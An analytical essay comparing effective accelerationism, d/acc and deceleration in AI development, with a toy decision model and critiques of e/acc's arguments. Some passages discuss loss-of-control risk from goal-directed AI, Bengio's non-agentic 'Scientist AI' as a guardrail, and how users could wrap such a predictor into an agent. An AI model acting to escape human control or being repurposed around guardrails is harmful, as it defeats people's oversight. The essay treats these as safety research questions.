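# Accelerate, slow down or steer around the danger: e/acc, de/acc and how easy a safe path to advanced AI is

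## What e/acc, d/acc and de/acc stand for

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. Some of its opponents want to speed up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones and to keep power widely spread. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, named this position d/acc in 2023. Other opponents want deceleration, which means slowing, pausing or stopping the development of the most capable AI. The label "de/acc" could mean either position.

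All sides of the debate use four terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a capable person, though researchers and companies set the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend it to have. An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Much of the disagreement over speed is about how likely a superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe if its alignment fails.

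### From accelerationism to e/acc

The theorist Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" as a criticism of a handful of French thinkers of the 1970s, among them Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard. Marx had held that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. According to an introduction on e-flux, an art and theory journal, Noys took these thinkers to reply that one should crash through the barrier by turning capitalism against itself. When interest in such ideas revived early in this century, the British philosopher Nick Land became the central figure. Land writes about acceleration as something already under way and moving faster than people can think about it. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* opens by advising readers to make up their minds quickly.

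A left-wing current wanted the same momentum for a different end. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, describes a cultural movement that embraced technology and abstract thought to break through to a future after capitalism. By 2017 the factions were using short tags ending in "/acc". One was U/ACC, for unconditional accelerationism, and left/acc and right/acc were others in the same Twitter scene. Critics of U/ACC complained that it gave nobody anything to do. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) conceded this, at least in the sense that people on the left usually meant.

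E/acc kept the suffix but changed the purpose. The "e" is a jab at effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported research on AI risk. The earliest posts date from 31 May and 1 June 2022, according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. Most accounts credit them to a pseudonymous user, "Beff Jezos", who announced e/acc that May and invited readers to join "this new endeavour". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that he later admitted the announcement was something of a joke. Forbes afterwards identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded an AI hardware company.

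This gives Jezos a little too much credit. Know Your Meme attributes the first written definition to another user, "swarthy", who published it on 31 May under a handle close to "Zesty". Jezos said in a live audio conversation on Twitter that he thought "Zesty" had come up with the name, according to a rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Jezos and a second pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, published the better-known statement of principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in July 2022. It refers readers to the "original post by Swarthy" and credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. E/acc therefore keeps some of Land's thinking, but not the wish to get past capitalism.

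Investors and founders then spread the label. In the same conversation the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called himself "an un-ironic accelerationist". He said that most accelerationists, left or right, had wanted to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted more growth and technology because people need them. He asked whether this counted as e/acc, and Jezos told him he had it exactly right. Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and the founders of several software companies also took an interest, and some of these people put "e/acc" in their online names and profiles. In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which named Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, the manifesto formalized a view that technology executives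 already held.

The e/acc label is popular, but what it commits anyone to is less clear. Bayeslord told Andreessen that the founders had been too busy to write long rebuttals and had just put out some principles, which left critics with little to attack. Outsiders have interpreted the label in opposite ways. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) summed up the programme as AGI by any means necessary with no single party or government in charge, and concluded that the result would be to replace humanity with machines. The founders have said repeatedly that they favour alignment work. Bayeslord calls it valuable "reliability engineering" and objects to letting fear set the direction of technology. Buterin's summary is the mildest. He describes e/acc as an appreciation of the huge benefits of technological progress and a wish to have them sooner. All three descriptions share a preference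 for speed, which is about all one can safely infer from "e/acc" in somebody's profile.

### "Decel", d/acc and de/acc

"Decel", short for decelerationist, is the movement's name for its opponents, and it began as an insult. In the 2023 conversation, the speakers portrayed decels as rich, sheltered people who interfere with the free flow of information, and Jezos spoke of a "decel psyop". He also argued that anyone who wants to steer a complicated system must first reduce its variety, so the wish to slow things down and the wish for control "are the same goal".

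A conspicuous target appeared later that month, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The word "decel" soon came into general use. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defines a decel neutrally, as someone who thinks AI and other new technologies are moving fast enough to cause very serious problems and that people should deliberately slow them down. In its sample sentences, from a November 2023 news article, decels still want new AI and "just want to be more careful about it".

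The insult therefore covers some very different people. A signatory of the letter might want a six-month delay in one branch of one industry and rapid progress everywhere else. When e/acc writers attack decels, they often mean people who are timid about technology in general, or even supporters of degrowth, the view that economies should shrink. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (Okolo, 2025) describes the movement as opposing both "AI doomers" and "decelerationists", although a person can expect disaster from AI without believing that a pause would work. As a neutral term, "deceleration" is narrower and applies only to the most capable AI.

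Buterin (2023) answered e/acc in *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that delay is very harmful, and illustrated the disagreement with three pictures of a person on a path. The anti-technology picture shows safety behind and dystopia ahead, and the accelerationist picture shows danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin's own picture also shows danger behind, but several paths ahead, some good and some bad. On this view, choosing a good path matters more than moving fast, and he did not expect the profit motive alone to lead people to a good one.

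He called this philosophy d/acc. Buterin wrote that the "d" can stand for many things, chiefly defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential", and advised readers to begin with defence. D/acc would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself, such as vaccines that any hospital can produce, equipment that cleans indoor air and software that is hard to break into, rather than those that make it easier to harm others. It would also prefer versions that work without a powerful central authority. Buterin traced its core idea to "differential technology development", a concept from the literature of effective altruism, the movement that e/acc was set up to mock.

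Because the "d" can stand for so many things, people also use d/acc loosely. The d/acc Research Group's *Introduction* keeps all four meanings. *d/acc Discovery Day*, on a day of talks at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, defines the term as "decentralized accelerationism", although it lists defensive technology among d/acc's values. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin wrote that some people who adopt the label say outright that their focus is offence.

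"De/acc" is less clearly defined than e/acc or d/acc. It has no known founding text like the e/acc posts of May 2022 or the d/acc essay of November 2023, and so no known author whose intention could settle what it means. The closest related term is "def/acc", short for defensive acceleration, which a start-up programme used as a name. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours advertised that programme alongside its podcast interview with Buterin. The spelling doesn't settle the meaning either, because "defensive", "decentralised", "democratic" and "deceleration" all begin with "de". De/acc could therefore be another spelling of d/acc, or it could mean deceleration, which e/acc supporters accuse their opponents of wanting.

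The choice between the readings of de/acc matters because Buterin defines d/acc partly by contrast with deceleration. He presents it as a brighter alternative to "domination, deceleration and doom", and argues that holding technology back can work for a while in some fields but not forever. Someone who says they support de/acc might want more vaccine factories, a halt to the training of large AI models, or both.

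### Speed, order and control

Much of the confusion comes from using one label for three questions. The first is how fast AI should develop. The second is which technologies should come first. Two countries could reach the same level of AI in the same year, one with secure computer networks and good pandemic defences already in place and the other without them. The third is whether the technology should be controlled by one company, one government, an international body or many people with no one in overall charge. Two days after Buterin's first essay appeared, Nielsen (2023) similarly observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the essay's stance was not solely one of "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

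Buterin's 2025 essay separates the questions by removing one part of d/acc at a time. Without the preference for defence, d/acc becomes a decentralised form of e/acc, in which many people build powerful AI and nobody makes sure that protection keeps up. Without decentralisation, it becomes central control for the sake of safety. His extreme case is a scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to inspect. The scenario comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that also alarmed the founders of e/acc. Bayeslord named the paper as one of the things that got him started, though he described the scenario as a recommendation, whereas Buterin calls it hypothetical. Finally, without acceleration, d/acc becomes an effort to slow technology down.

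The table compares the three positions on each question. De/acc has no separate row because it would have to share another position's row.

| | How fast should AI develop? | Which technologies should come first? | Who should control them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e/acc** | As fast as possible | Whatever competition and free markets favour | No single party or government; many competing firms and people |
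| **d/acc** | Fast in general, with caution about superintelligence and possibly a temporary brake | Those that favour defence over attack and spread power | Many people and institutions, with humans keeping the ability to direct AI |
| **Deceleration** | More slowly than now, or not at all for a time, at the most capable end | Safety research, testing and oversight, ahead of more capable AI | No single answer; many proposals rely on governments to enforce a limit |

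The table's "temporary brake" under d/acc comes from Buterin's 2025 essay, where he responded to AI safety researchers' objection that AGI might be only a few years away and that building defences would take too long. He preferred to begin with legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he wrote, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Few decelerationists would ask for much more than that in an emergency. The difference is that Buterin wants the option available but hopes not to use it, so d/acc and deceleration are closer on speed than their names suggest.

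The other cell is the last one in the bottom row. The open letter of 2023 asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause quickly by themselves, and it called for new auditing and certification systems. This fits Jezos's picture of people who slow things down in order to take charge. But people can also want a slower pace without wanting control. In November 2023 Buterin ran polls on three platforms asking whether people would rather see a technology too dangerous to release to everyone monopolised or delayed by ten years. Delay won by a wide margin for each of the three possible monopolists he proposed. Informal polls of one man's followers are weak evidence about the public, but they did find people who would accept a slower pace because they do not want anyone in control. *AISN #27*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group,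 likewise presented d/acc as an alternative to putting governments in charge of AI for everyone's protection.

None of the labels covers an answer that depends on the facts, such as the conditional view that accelerating AI is right only if its dangers are easy to avoid.

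## What it means for a danger to be easy to sidestep

On the conditional view, accelerating AI is right only if the dangers are easy to sidestep. Someone who holds this view can still oppose acceleration when the dangers are easy to sidestep, for another reason such as mass unemployment. People tend to mistake the view for its converse, that acceleration is right if the dangers are easy to sidestep. Whether the converse is true depends on what "sidestep" means.

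"Accelerating" needs a baseline too. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2026) defended acceleration against longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. A commenter, titotal, replied that an accelerationist, in the literal sense, thinks AI is progressing too slowly now, and asked how fast it should go. For the conditional view, a useful baseline is a safer path that developers could take instead, so accelerating means taking the fast path over the safer one.

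### Three ways around a danger

The most optimistic meaning of "sidestep" is that even developers in a hurry avoid the danger by default, as they make something people want. A company will struggle to sell an assistant that ignores its instructions, so it has a commercial reason to build one that follows them. Barnett thinks AI will go roughly this way. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed the next version, and that a pause would mostly interrupt that process. If he is right, the ease of avoiding the danger supports acceleration, because a slower developer would face the same small risk and arrive later.

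This depends on the early mistakes being small enough to learn from and on alignment being fairly easy. Barnett wrote that technology powerful enough to destroy humanity could "just as easily" cure ageing. Aaron, a commenter under the post, objected that curing ageing is one specific goal, whereas destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal that an AI pursued on a large enough scale. The objection seems fair, because the good outcome is just as easy to reach only if people can reliably aim the AI at it. A believer in avoidance by default still has to show that they can.

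Avoidance by choice is different because the danger goes away only if someone does something they would not otherwise have done, such as testing a model for another six months or building defences before the thing they defend against. The easier this is to do, the weaker the case for the fast path. If a seat belt removes most of the danger of a car journey, that is a reason to wear it, and the more comfortable it is, the less excuse there is not to. In the same way, a proof that a six-month delay would remove nearly all the risk from AI would be wonderful news and an argument for delaying.

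Two people can therefore agree that AI risk is "very solvable" but want opposite policies, because one means that companies will solve it in the ordinary course of business, while the other means that they could solve it if they paused to work on it.

Avoidance by substitution means getting the benefits of a superintelligent agent from a different kind of AI. Nobody has to align such an agent if nobody builds one, and perhaps narrow programs, or systems that answer questions without pursuing goals, could do most of what people want from it. If this is easy, that is a reason to develop the substitute quickly and not develop general AI. A supporter could call that accelerating AI, but it isn't what people in e/acc mean by the term.

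The converse of the conditional view therefore holds for avoidance by default but not for the other two. The rest of the analysis mostly concerns the safer path, because that is the case that involves a choice.

### What makes a safer path easy

A safer path is easy if people know it, it requires little time, money or effort, and everyone whose choice matters follows it. A path can meet some of these conditions but not others. Researchers might find a reliable method that takes thirty years, or a quick, inexpensive one that every company but one adopts.

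Knowing a path requires more than having an idea that might work. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, sets a demanding standard for autonomous systems in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay on keeping AI under human control. He writes that a guarantee should be a number for the probability of an outcome, together with a reason to believe the number. A developer who says only that a model "seems aligned" has given neither. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already work this way when they publish the expected time between failures of a component.

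The losses from avoiding a danger are harder to measure, because they depend on who is counting and what they count. A year's delay would deprive a patient with six months to live of everything AI medicine might have offered. Someone who adds up the value of all future generations would count the same delay as almost no loss. A company may lose its lead over a rival, which need not harm the public.

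Uptake is the condition engineers can do least about. A group led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a technical path to safer AI, but its paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), stresses that technical solutions alone cannot deal with the risks that people will misuse the system or turn it into an agent, and also calls for legislation and international treaties. Aguirre likewise wants people to set limits on AI "via our governments". Rivalry between companies and between states could defeat both plans.

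The conditions also affect one another. If a safer path requires each developer to give up less, more of them will probably take it. Bengio and colleagues hope for a similar effect between countries, where governments might find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous kinds of AI if the world could get many of AI's benefits safely. That hope doesn't account for governments that want military advantage more than benefits such as medicine.

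### A small model of the choice

A simple model shows how the conditions combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. Let a good outcome reached without delay be worth 1, and let a catastrophe be worth 0. Four quantities matter:

- r is the risk of catastrophe on the fast path.
- s is the risk on the safer path.
- c is the share of value lost to delay.
- u is uptake, the probability that all the developers and states that matter take the safer path.

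The fast path is worth 1 − r. On the safer path the risk is s if uptake succeeds and r if it fails, which averages out at u·s + (1 − u)·r. The world pays for the delay in both cases, because the careful developers have already waited by the time somebody else ignores the agreement. The safer path therefore wins when

(1 − c)(1 − [u·s + (1 − u)·r]) > 1 − r.

Rearranging gives the uptake that the safer path needs:

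u > c(1 − r) / [(1 − c)(r − s)].

The fraction divides the loss from the delay by the safety gained. The table shows the result for four cases.

| Risk on the fast path (r) | Risk on the safer path (s) | Value lost to delay (c) | Uptake needed (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2% | About 11% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | About 59% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | No uptake is enough |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2% | No uptake is enough |

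In the top row the fast path is worth 0.80. The safer path is worth 0.784 if uptake is certain to fail and 0.931 if it is certain to succeed, so it becomes the better choice once the chance of uptake passes about 11 per cent. A one-in-eight chance of general cooperation is therefore enough to justify the safer path in this example, because the delay loses little value and the gain in safety is large. The common argument that slowing down is pointless because somebody else will carry on regardless can thus fail even when somebody else probably would carry on.

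If the delay loses 20 per cent of the value, the safer path is worth only 0.76 even if everybody takes it, which is less than the riskier path's 0.80. With these two risks, the safer path can't be better if the delay loses more than about 16 per cent.

In the bottom row, the safer path halves the risk but is still the worse choice. It reduces the risk by only half of 1 per cent, so the delay is worthwhile only if the loss from it is about 0.5 per cent or less. This is how the choice looks to somebody who believes in avoidance by default. E/acc supporters and decelerationists can both reason well and still talk past each other because they put different numbers in the first column.

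Barnett reasons this way. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Many decelerationists could agree with him about both, though they would dispute his beliefs that the risk is very low to begin with (a claim about r) and that delay would hardly reduce it (a claim about the gap between r and s).

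The model leaves out how confident people are that the safer path works. One way to include this is to let k be the probability that the path reduces the risk to s, with the risk otherwise staying at r. Then k times u replaces u. If the loss from delay is 10 per cent, that product has to exceed 59 per cent. Someone who is 70 per cent confident in the path would need uptake of about 85 per cent, and someone who is 50 per cent confident should not accept the delay even with full uptake.

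Another simplification makes the safer path look better than it is. The model assumes that failed uptake puts the world back where it would have been, only later. But if careful developers wait while careless ones do not, the careless ones may reach advanced AI first, and the risk could be higher than r. If it rises from 20 to 25 per cent in the top row, the uptake needed triples, from 11 to about 33 per cent. The model errs in the other direction by ignoring any good that partial uptake might do. It also treats the delay as a single block, whereas Nick Bostrom has tabulated how long a delay should last on different assumptions.

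### Getting the benefits from other kinds of AI

Avoidance by substitution is attractive because it might make r irrelevant. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised 2025) proposes that humanity "close the gates" to AI that is at once autonomous, general and more capable than people. Aguirre calls what remains tool AI. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is superhuman but can do nothing else. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. Aguirre thinks systems with two of the three properties would be more useful, more dangerous and much harder to manage, but he would allow them with care. Tool AI can still hurt people, and he compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

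Bengio and colleagues divide the problem in a similar way. They describe an agent as having intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. They claim that an AI must have all three to threaten human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. A narrow AI, for example, has little intelligence outside its speciality. Their proposal, "Scientist AI", keeps the intelligence broad, removes the goals and limits the system's actions to answering questions.

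The 2025 design combines a world model, which produces theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system weighs all the plausible theories rather than relying on only the most likely one, and it keeps no memory from one question to the next. In scientific work, it could suggest the experiment that would best distinguish between two theories, and people would run it. Developers could also use it as a guardrail for an AI agent, where it would estimate how likely each action is to cause harm and block the risky ones.

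Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) offer a formal argument for this path in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would present most texts in the training data as records of who claimed what, so that the system has to work out whether a claim is true instead of repeating it because it is common. Training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers on the world, so it would not directly push the system towards answers that steer events, although the system could still predict what its answers would cause.

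Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous system, meaning one that would add more than a chosen amount of risk even with a guardrail in place:

probability of a dangerous system ≤ C × R.

They group possible systems by how badly they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R should be tiny because a serious harm would take many mistakes that all point the same way. Their example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements for each user. If one system in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of systems that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this number only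 as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. They argue that C should also be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm.

The theorem is a few lines of algebra, and its usefulness depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous systems, but finding none would not establish it. The step that turns raw text into records of claims has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. By Aguirre's standard for a guarantee, the theorem supplies part of a reason but no number. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried its inference methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. This path is so far only a promising design, which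 puts k well below 1 for a decision about whether to hold back general AI today.

Aguirre is confident that tool AI can give people "(almost) everything humanity wants". Companies have barely begun to exploit the systems that exist, and narrow programs already outperform people at several tasks, including some kinds of scientific prediction. Medicine already has biologists and chemists, who would make good use of better instruments. He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he argues that if people wait until they can build AGI safely, almost everyone still gets the benefits, whereas if they rush they could lose everything. "Almost everyone" is accurate for a short wait, but a wait of several decades would leave out a large share of the people now alive.

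The comments on Barnett's post contain a sharper disagreement about how much benefit a safer path would sacrifice. Guy Raveh suggested in February 2026 that developers could speed up beneficial tools and slow down large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He thought most of AI's contributions to science so far had come from biology programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Barnett answered in March that AlphaFold would do much less for human health than general-purpose agents able to replace workers in many jobs, because medical progress needs factories, supply chains and hospitals as well as discoveries. He wrote that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because nobody could yet liquefy helium on an industrial scale. He concluded that the benefits and dangers of general agents are inseparable, because their usefulness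 is "precisely what makes them risky."

Barnett's MRI example is a good reason to think that general agents would be more useful than narrow tools, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that the benefits are out of reach without them. People eventually built the helium plants and the scanners without any AI, so the example suggests only that substitution slows progress, which raises c. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, doubted that even general AI would bring the benefits quickly. He recalled that a new drug takes at least seven years to win approval, and thought this would hold even if an AI could invent the drug instantly.

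The stronger claim is that nobody can have the usefulness without the danger. The Scientist AI proposal depends on this being false, at least for work that consists of understanding something. Finding out which theory fits the data, or which molecule binds to a protein, does not obviously require a machine with goals, and AlphaFold shows that some valuable work of this kind can be done without one. The claim is more convincing for jobs. A company that buys a digital worker wants it to plan and act with little supervision, and those are the properties that worry Bengio and Aguirre. How much we would lose by substituting safer systems therefore depends on how much of AI's promise lies in work like protein folding and how much in work like running a business. The AlphaFold and helium examples are not enough to settle that.

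Uptake is a problem for substitutes too, because someone can turn a question-answering system into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could keep asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer with ordinary software, and feed the results back in. They would use guardrails, security and the law to stop this. The 2026 theorem does not cover this case, since it leaves out deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that people build on top of the system.

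Tool AI also has dangers. A person who wants to make a chemical weapon currently has to recruit a team of chemists, but a capable tool might do the team's work. When asked whether people can manage such tools, Aguirre answers "a clear...maybe". He would tightly restrict the public release of powerful tools, which is in tension with d/acc's aim of spreading technology widely. In an essay series he discussed on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he also calls for legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation. So s is above zero in a world of tools, and keeping it low requires much the same political effort as any other safer path.

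### When there is no safer path

Now suppose that every route to advanced AI is equally dangerous, with r and s both at 50 per cent. Delay then doesn't reduce the risk, so the fast path comes out better in the model at any level of uptake. A danger that nobody can sidestep seems to justify acceleration just as much as one that goes away by default.

The result looks absurd because the model has so far assumed that somebody will eventually build advanced AI. Let w be the value of never building it, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The gamble is worth 0.5, so building is better only if w is below 0.5. For any risk r, building is better when w is less than 1 − r.

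The conditional view, that acceleration is right only if the dangers are easy to sidestep, assumes that not building is otherwise worth more than the gamble. Someone who thinks humanity could have a splendid future without superintelligence might set w at 0.9, and would refuse any risk above 10 per cent. Someone who thinks nearly everything worth having depends on superintelligence, including an end to ageing, might set w at 0.2. By this arithmetic, that person should accept any risk below 80 per cent, and the conditional view is false for them. Many people would take that as a reason to distrust the arithmetic, which leaves out the question of whether anyone may stake other people's lives on a gamble they never agreed to.

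The value of w also depends on who is right about tool AI. If tools can do nearly everything people hope for, a world that never builds superintelligence is a good one and w is high. If Barnett is right that the great benefits come from general agents, w is lower and a bigger risk becomes acceptable.

Even supporters of a ban do not set w at 1. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, look for ways to win a long-lasting international ban on research into advanced AI, but they say in a note that reliable alignment or control would be much more desirable than a blanket ban. They also argue that if a weaker ban forbids companies to deploy AI but research goes on, the systems keep improving and the temptation to use them grows. When such a ban gave way, very capable models would arrive all at once, probably with more risk than if people had deployed and tested them gradually.

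This lowers the value of trying never to build. Someone who sets w at 0.6 prefers a permanent ban to a 50 per cent gamble. But if the ban has only an even chance of lasting, and its collapse would bring a 70 per cent risk, attempting it is worth 0.45, which is less than the gamble's 0.5.

Sterri and Skjelbred describe a better case, in which a ban freezes the most capable systems while alignment research continues, until people can safely lift it. But this temporary ban is a delay, a safer path with a high c, and is worth taking only if the research lowers s enough to justify the wait.

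## The e/acc argument for going faster

The founders of e/acc made their case informally. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord introduce their 2022 statement of principles as "quickly put together point-form notes", and Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto consists largely of sentences that begin "We believe". These texts and the founders' interviews contain four separate arguments for going faster. Writing out the premises of each is useful because a good objection to one often doesn't refute the others.

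The arguments also rely on different parts of the simple model. Supporters of the fast path can claim that its risk (r) is very low, that the risk on any other path (s) is no lower, that uptake (u) is too unlikely, or that the value lost to delay (c) is too great.

### The argument from thermodynamics

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures free energy, meaning energy available to do work, and dissipates it.
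2. Living things do this better than dead matter, and intelligent ones do it best.
3. The universe therefore tends towards larger and more intelligent civilisations.
4. People ought to help this tendency along.
5. So people ought to accelerate AI.

The founders take the physics seriously. Hsu, in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, spent more than twenty minutes of an interview with Jezos on it. The first premise comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the process dissipative adaptation. It starts from a result about which changes are easy to undo. Suppose a small system sits in surroundings at temperature T while an outside force pushes it about. Take any sequence of changes, and compare its probability with that of the same sequence running backwards from where it ended:

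P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT).

Q is the heat the system gives off on the way, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the forward sequence is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. A change that gives off a lot of heat is therefore very unlikely to be reversed.

England proposes that this can make matter look designed. For example, particles might sit in a liquid shaken at a steady rhythm. Most arrangements absorb little energy from the shaking. Now and then the particles fall into one that absorbs it well, and the extra energy carries them over a barrier into a new arrangement before leaving as heat, so they probably won't go back. After many such steps, the particles may be well suited to absorbing energy from that rhythm, although they have no genes and nothing has bred them for it.

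Beff Jezos and Bayeslord claim much more than this. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy spread out so thinly that it can do no more work). But the exponential in the formula compares a change with its reversal, so it does not rank different futures by how much energy each dissipates. Which future happens also depends on how easily the system can reach each one.

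Even where the tendency holds, it has no special connection with minds. A forest fire dissipates the energy in the wood far faster than the animals living there would. The founders' wording obscures this because it changes what free energy is turned into. Early in the notes, matter turns it into entropy, as a fire does. In the later passage on following the "will of the universe", civilisations turn it into utility, which a fire does not produce.

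The fourth premise has a different problem. The first three describe what tends to happen, but the fourth tells people what to do, and physics alone can't justify that step. A reader who commented under the *Notes* imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Verdon (Jezos's real name) faced the objection in his debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, which has a segment of about ten minutes on "Is vs ought".

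A defender could repair the argument by saying that life and intelligence are good in themselves, and that thermodynamics only shows the direction in which things tend to develop. I think that is the most sympathetic reading, but it means the physics adds almost nothing to the argument.

It also removes the reason to hurry. If civilisation could last a billion years, with its value spread evenly over that time, a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of that value. If everybody took the safer path, it would be the better choice even if it cut the risk by only slightly more than that. Someone who wants as much intelligence in the universe as possible therefore has a reason to build AI eventually and to be very careful about it.

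In the model, the thermodynamic argument works only if r is low, and r is low partly because the argument changes what counts as a catastrophe. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biology as the basis of intelligence. On that view, machines could replace humanity and the outcome might still be a success, so r covers only the risk that intelligence itself dies out. Anyone who counts the death of everybody now alive as a catastrophe has to add that risk to r, and the argument gives them no reason to accept it. Many accelerationists would add it. The founders attribute the post-human view only to "parts of e/acc", Jezos included, and Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, insists that technology and markets work for people.

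### Would unconscious machines lose the competition?

Even someone willing to hand the future to machines might worry that the machines would be what philosophers call "zombies", beings that behave like conscious creatures but have no experiences. If a galaxy were full of highly intelligent zombies, no one in it would enjoy anything.

Beff Jezos and Bayeslord answer that there is no need to worry, because zombies (intelligent systems without consciousness) would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" against conscious forms of intelligence. They also posit that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale. That second claim, if true, rules out highly intelligent zombies, so there would be none to outcompete. If such zombies can exist, then consciousness isn't automatic, and the founders need to explain why it helps.

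The best evidence for their view is that evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness was useful, or at least came along with something useful. But this shows only that brains got their abilities that way. AI could get the same abilities without consciousness, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers.

Competition also rewards what a system does. A zombie that made the same plans and products as a conscious rival would do equally well, and it would do better if experience took extra energy to sustain. If a zombie is defined as a mind that lacks some valuable skill, such as monitoring its own reasoning, it would lose because it lacked that skill, but the winner might not feel anything either. Even if the winners were conscious, they might not be happy, since misery can motivate too.

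There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so experiments can't yet settle whether one is conscious. An argument for going fast needs more than a guess that future machines will be conscious, because if the guess is wrong, machines without consciousness might spread widely before anybody found out.

### If nobody can stop it, why argue for it?

The second argument is that resistance is futile.

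1. Companies and states that develop better technology outcompete those that don't.
2. No government or movement can hold all of them back.
3. Advanced AI will therefore arrive whatever anyone decides.
4. There is no point in resisting what will happen anyway.

The e/acc argument descends from Nick Land's picture of technology and capital as a single machine with its own momentum. Andreessen summarised that picture in a 2023 Twitter conversation (diyhpl.us published a rough transcript) and added that Land would say nobody can stop the machine. Near the end, Bayeslord said that acceleration was already happening and was built into how the universe works. He meant this partly as reassurance that the movement has no use for violence, which he disavowed, because its goal is arriving anyway.

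But the same people were worried that somebody might stop it. Bayeslord called the supply of computer chips the most fragile point in the system, since a break anywhere in the supply chain could halt production. Jezos said it might break at places such as Taiwan or ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-making machines. He feared that regulators would look for these points, and that Nvidia might one day sell its processors only to approved buyers. He also said that people in a culture that was too pessimistic would never reach the stars, which was why he had wanted to spread an optimistic one.

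Nuclear power is a difficult case for the claim that technological progress is inevitable. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States didn't build them. Andreessen blames bad ideas that "effectively outlawed" fission, and expects their supporters to try the same with fusion. Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, an interview with both founders, has a segment called "Will we botch AI like we botched nuclear?" If people botched nuclear power, they can stop a technology that has strong commercial and military backing. Andreessen himself closes by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined".

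Advocates can reply that AI's arrival is fixed but its date is open. Marx thought much the same about the end of capitalism, and wrote that a society could still shorten and lessen the birth pangs. This position is coherent, but if campaigning can bring the date forward, it can also push it back, and many decelerationists want only a delay of a few years. The slogan "accelerate or die" has a similar difficulty, because it makes sense as a warning only if people could fail to accelerate. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) criticises the slogan as a false choice.

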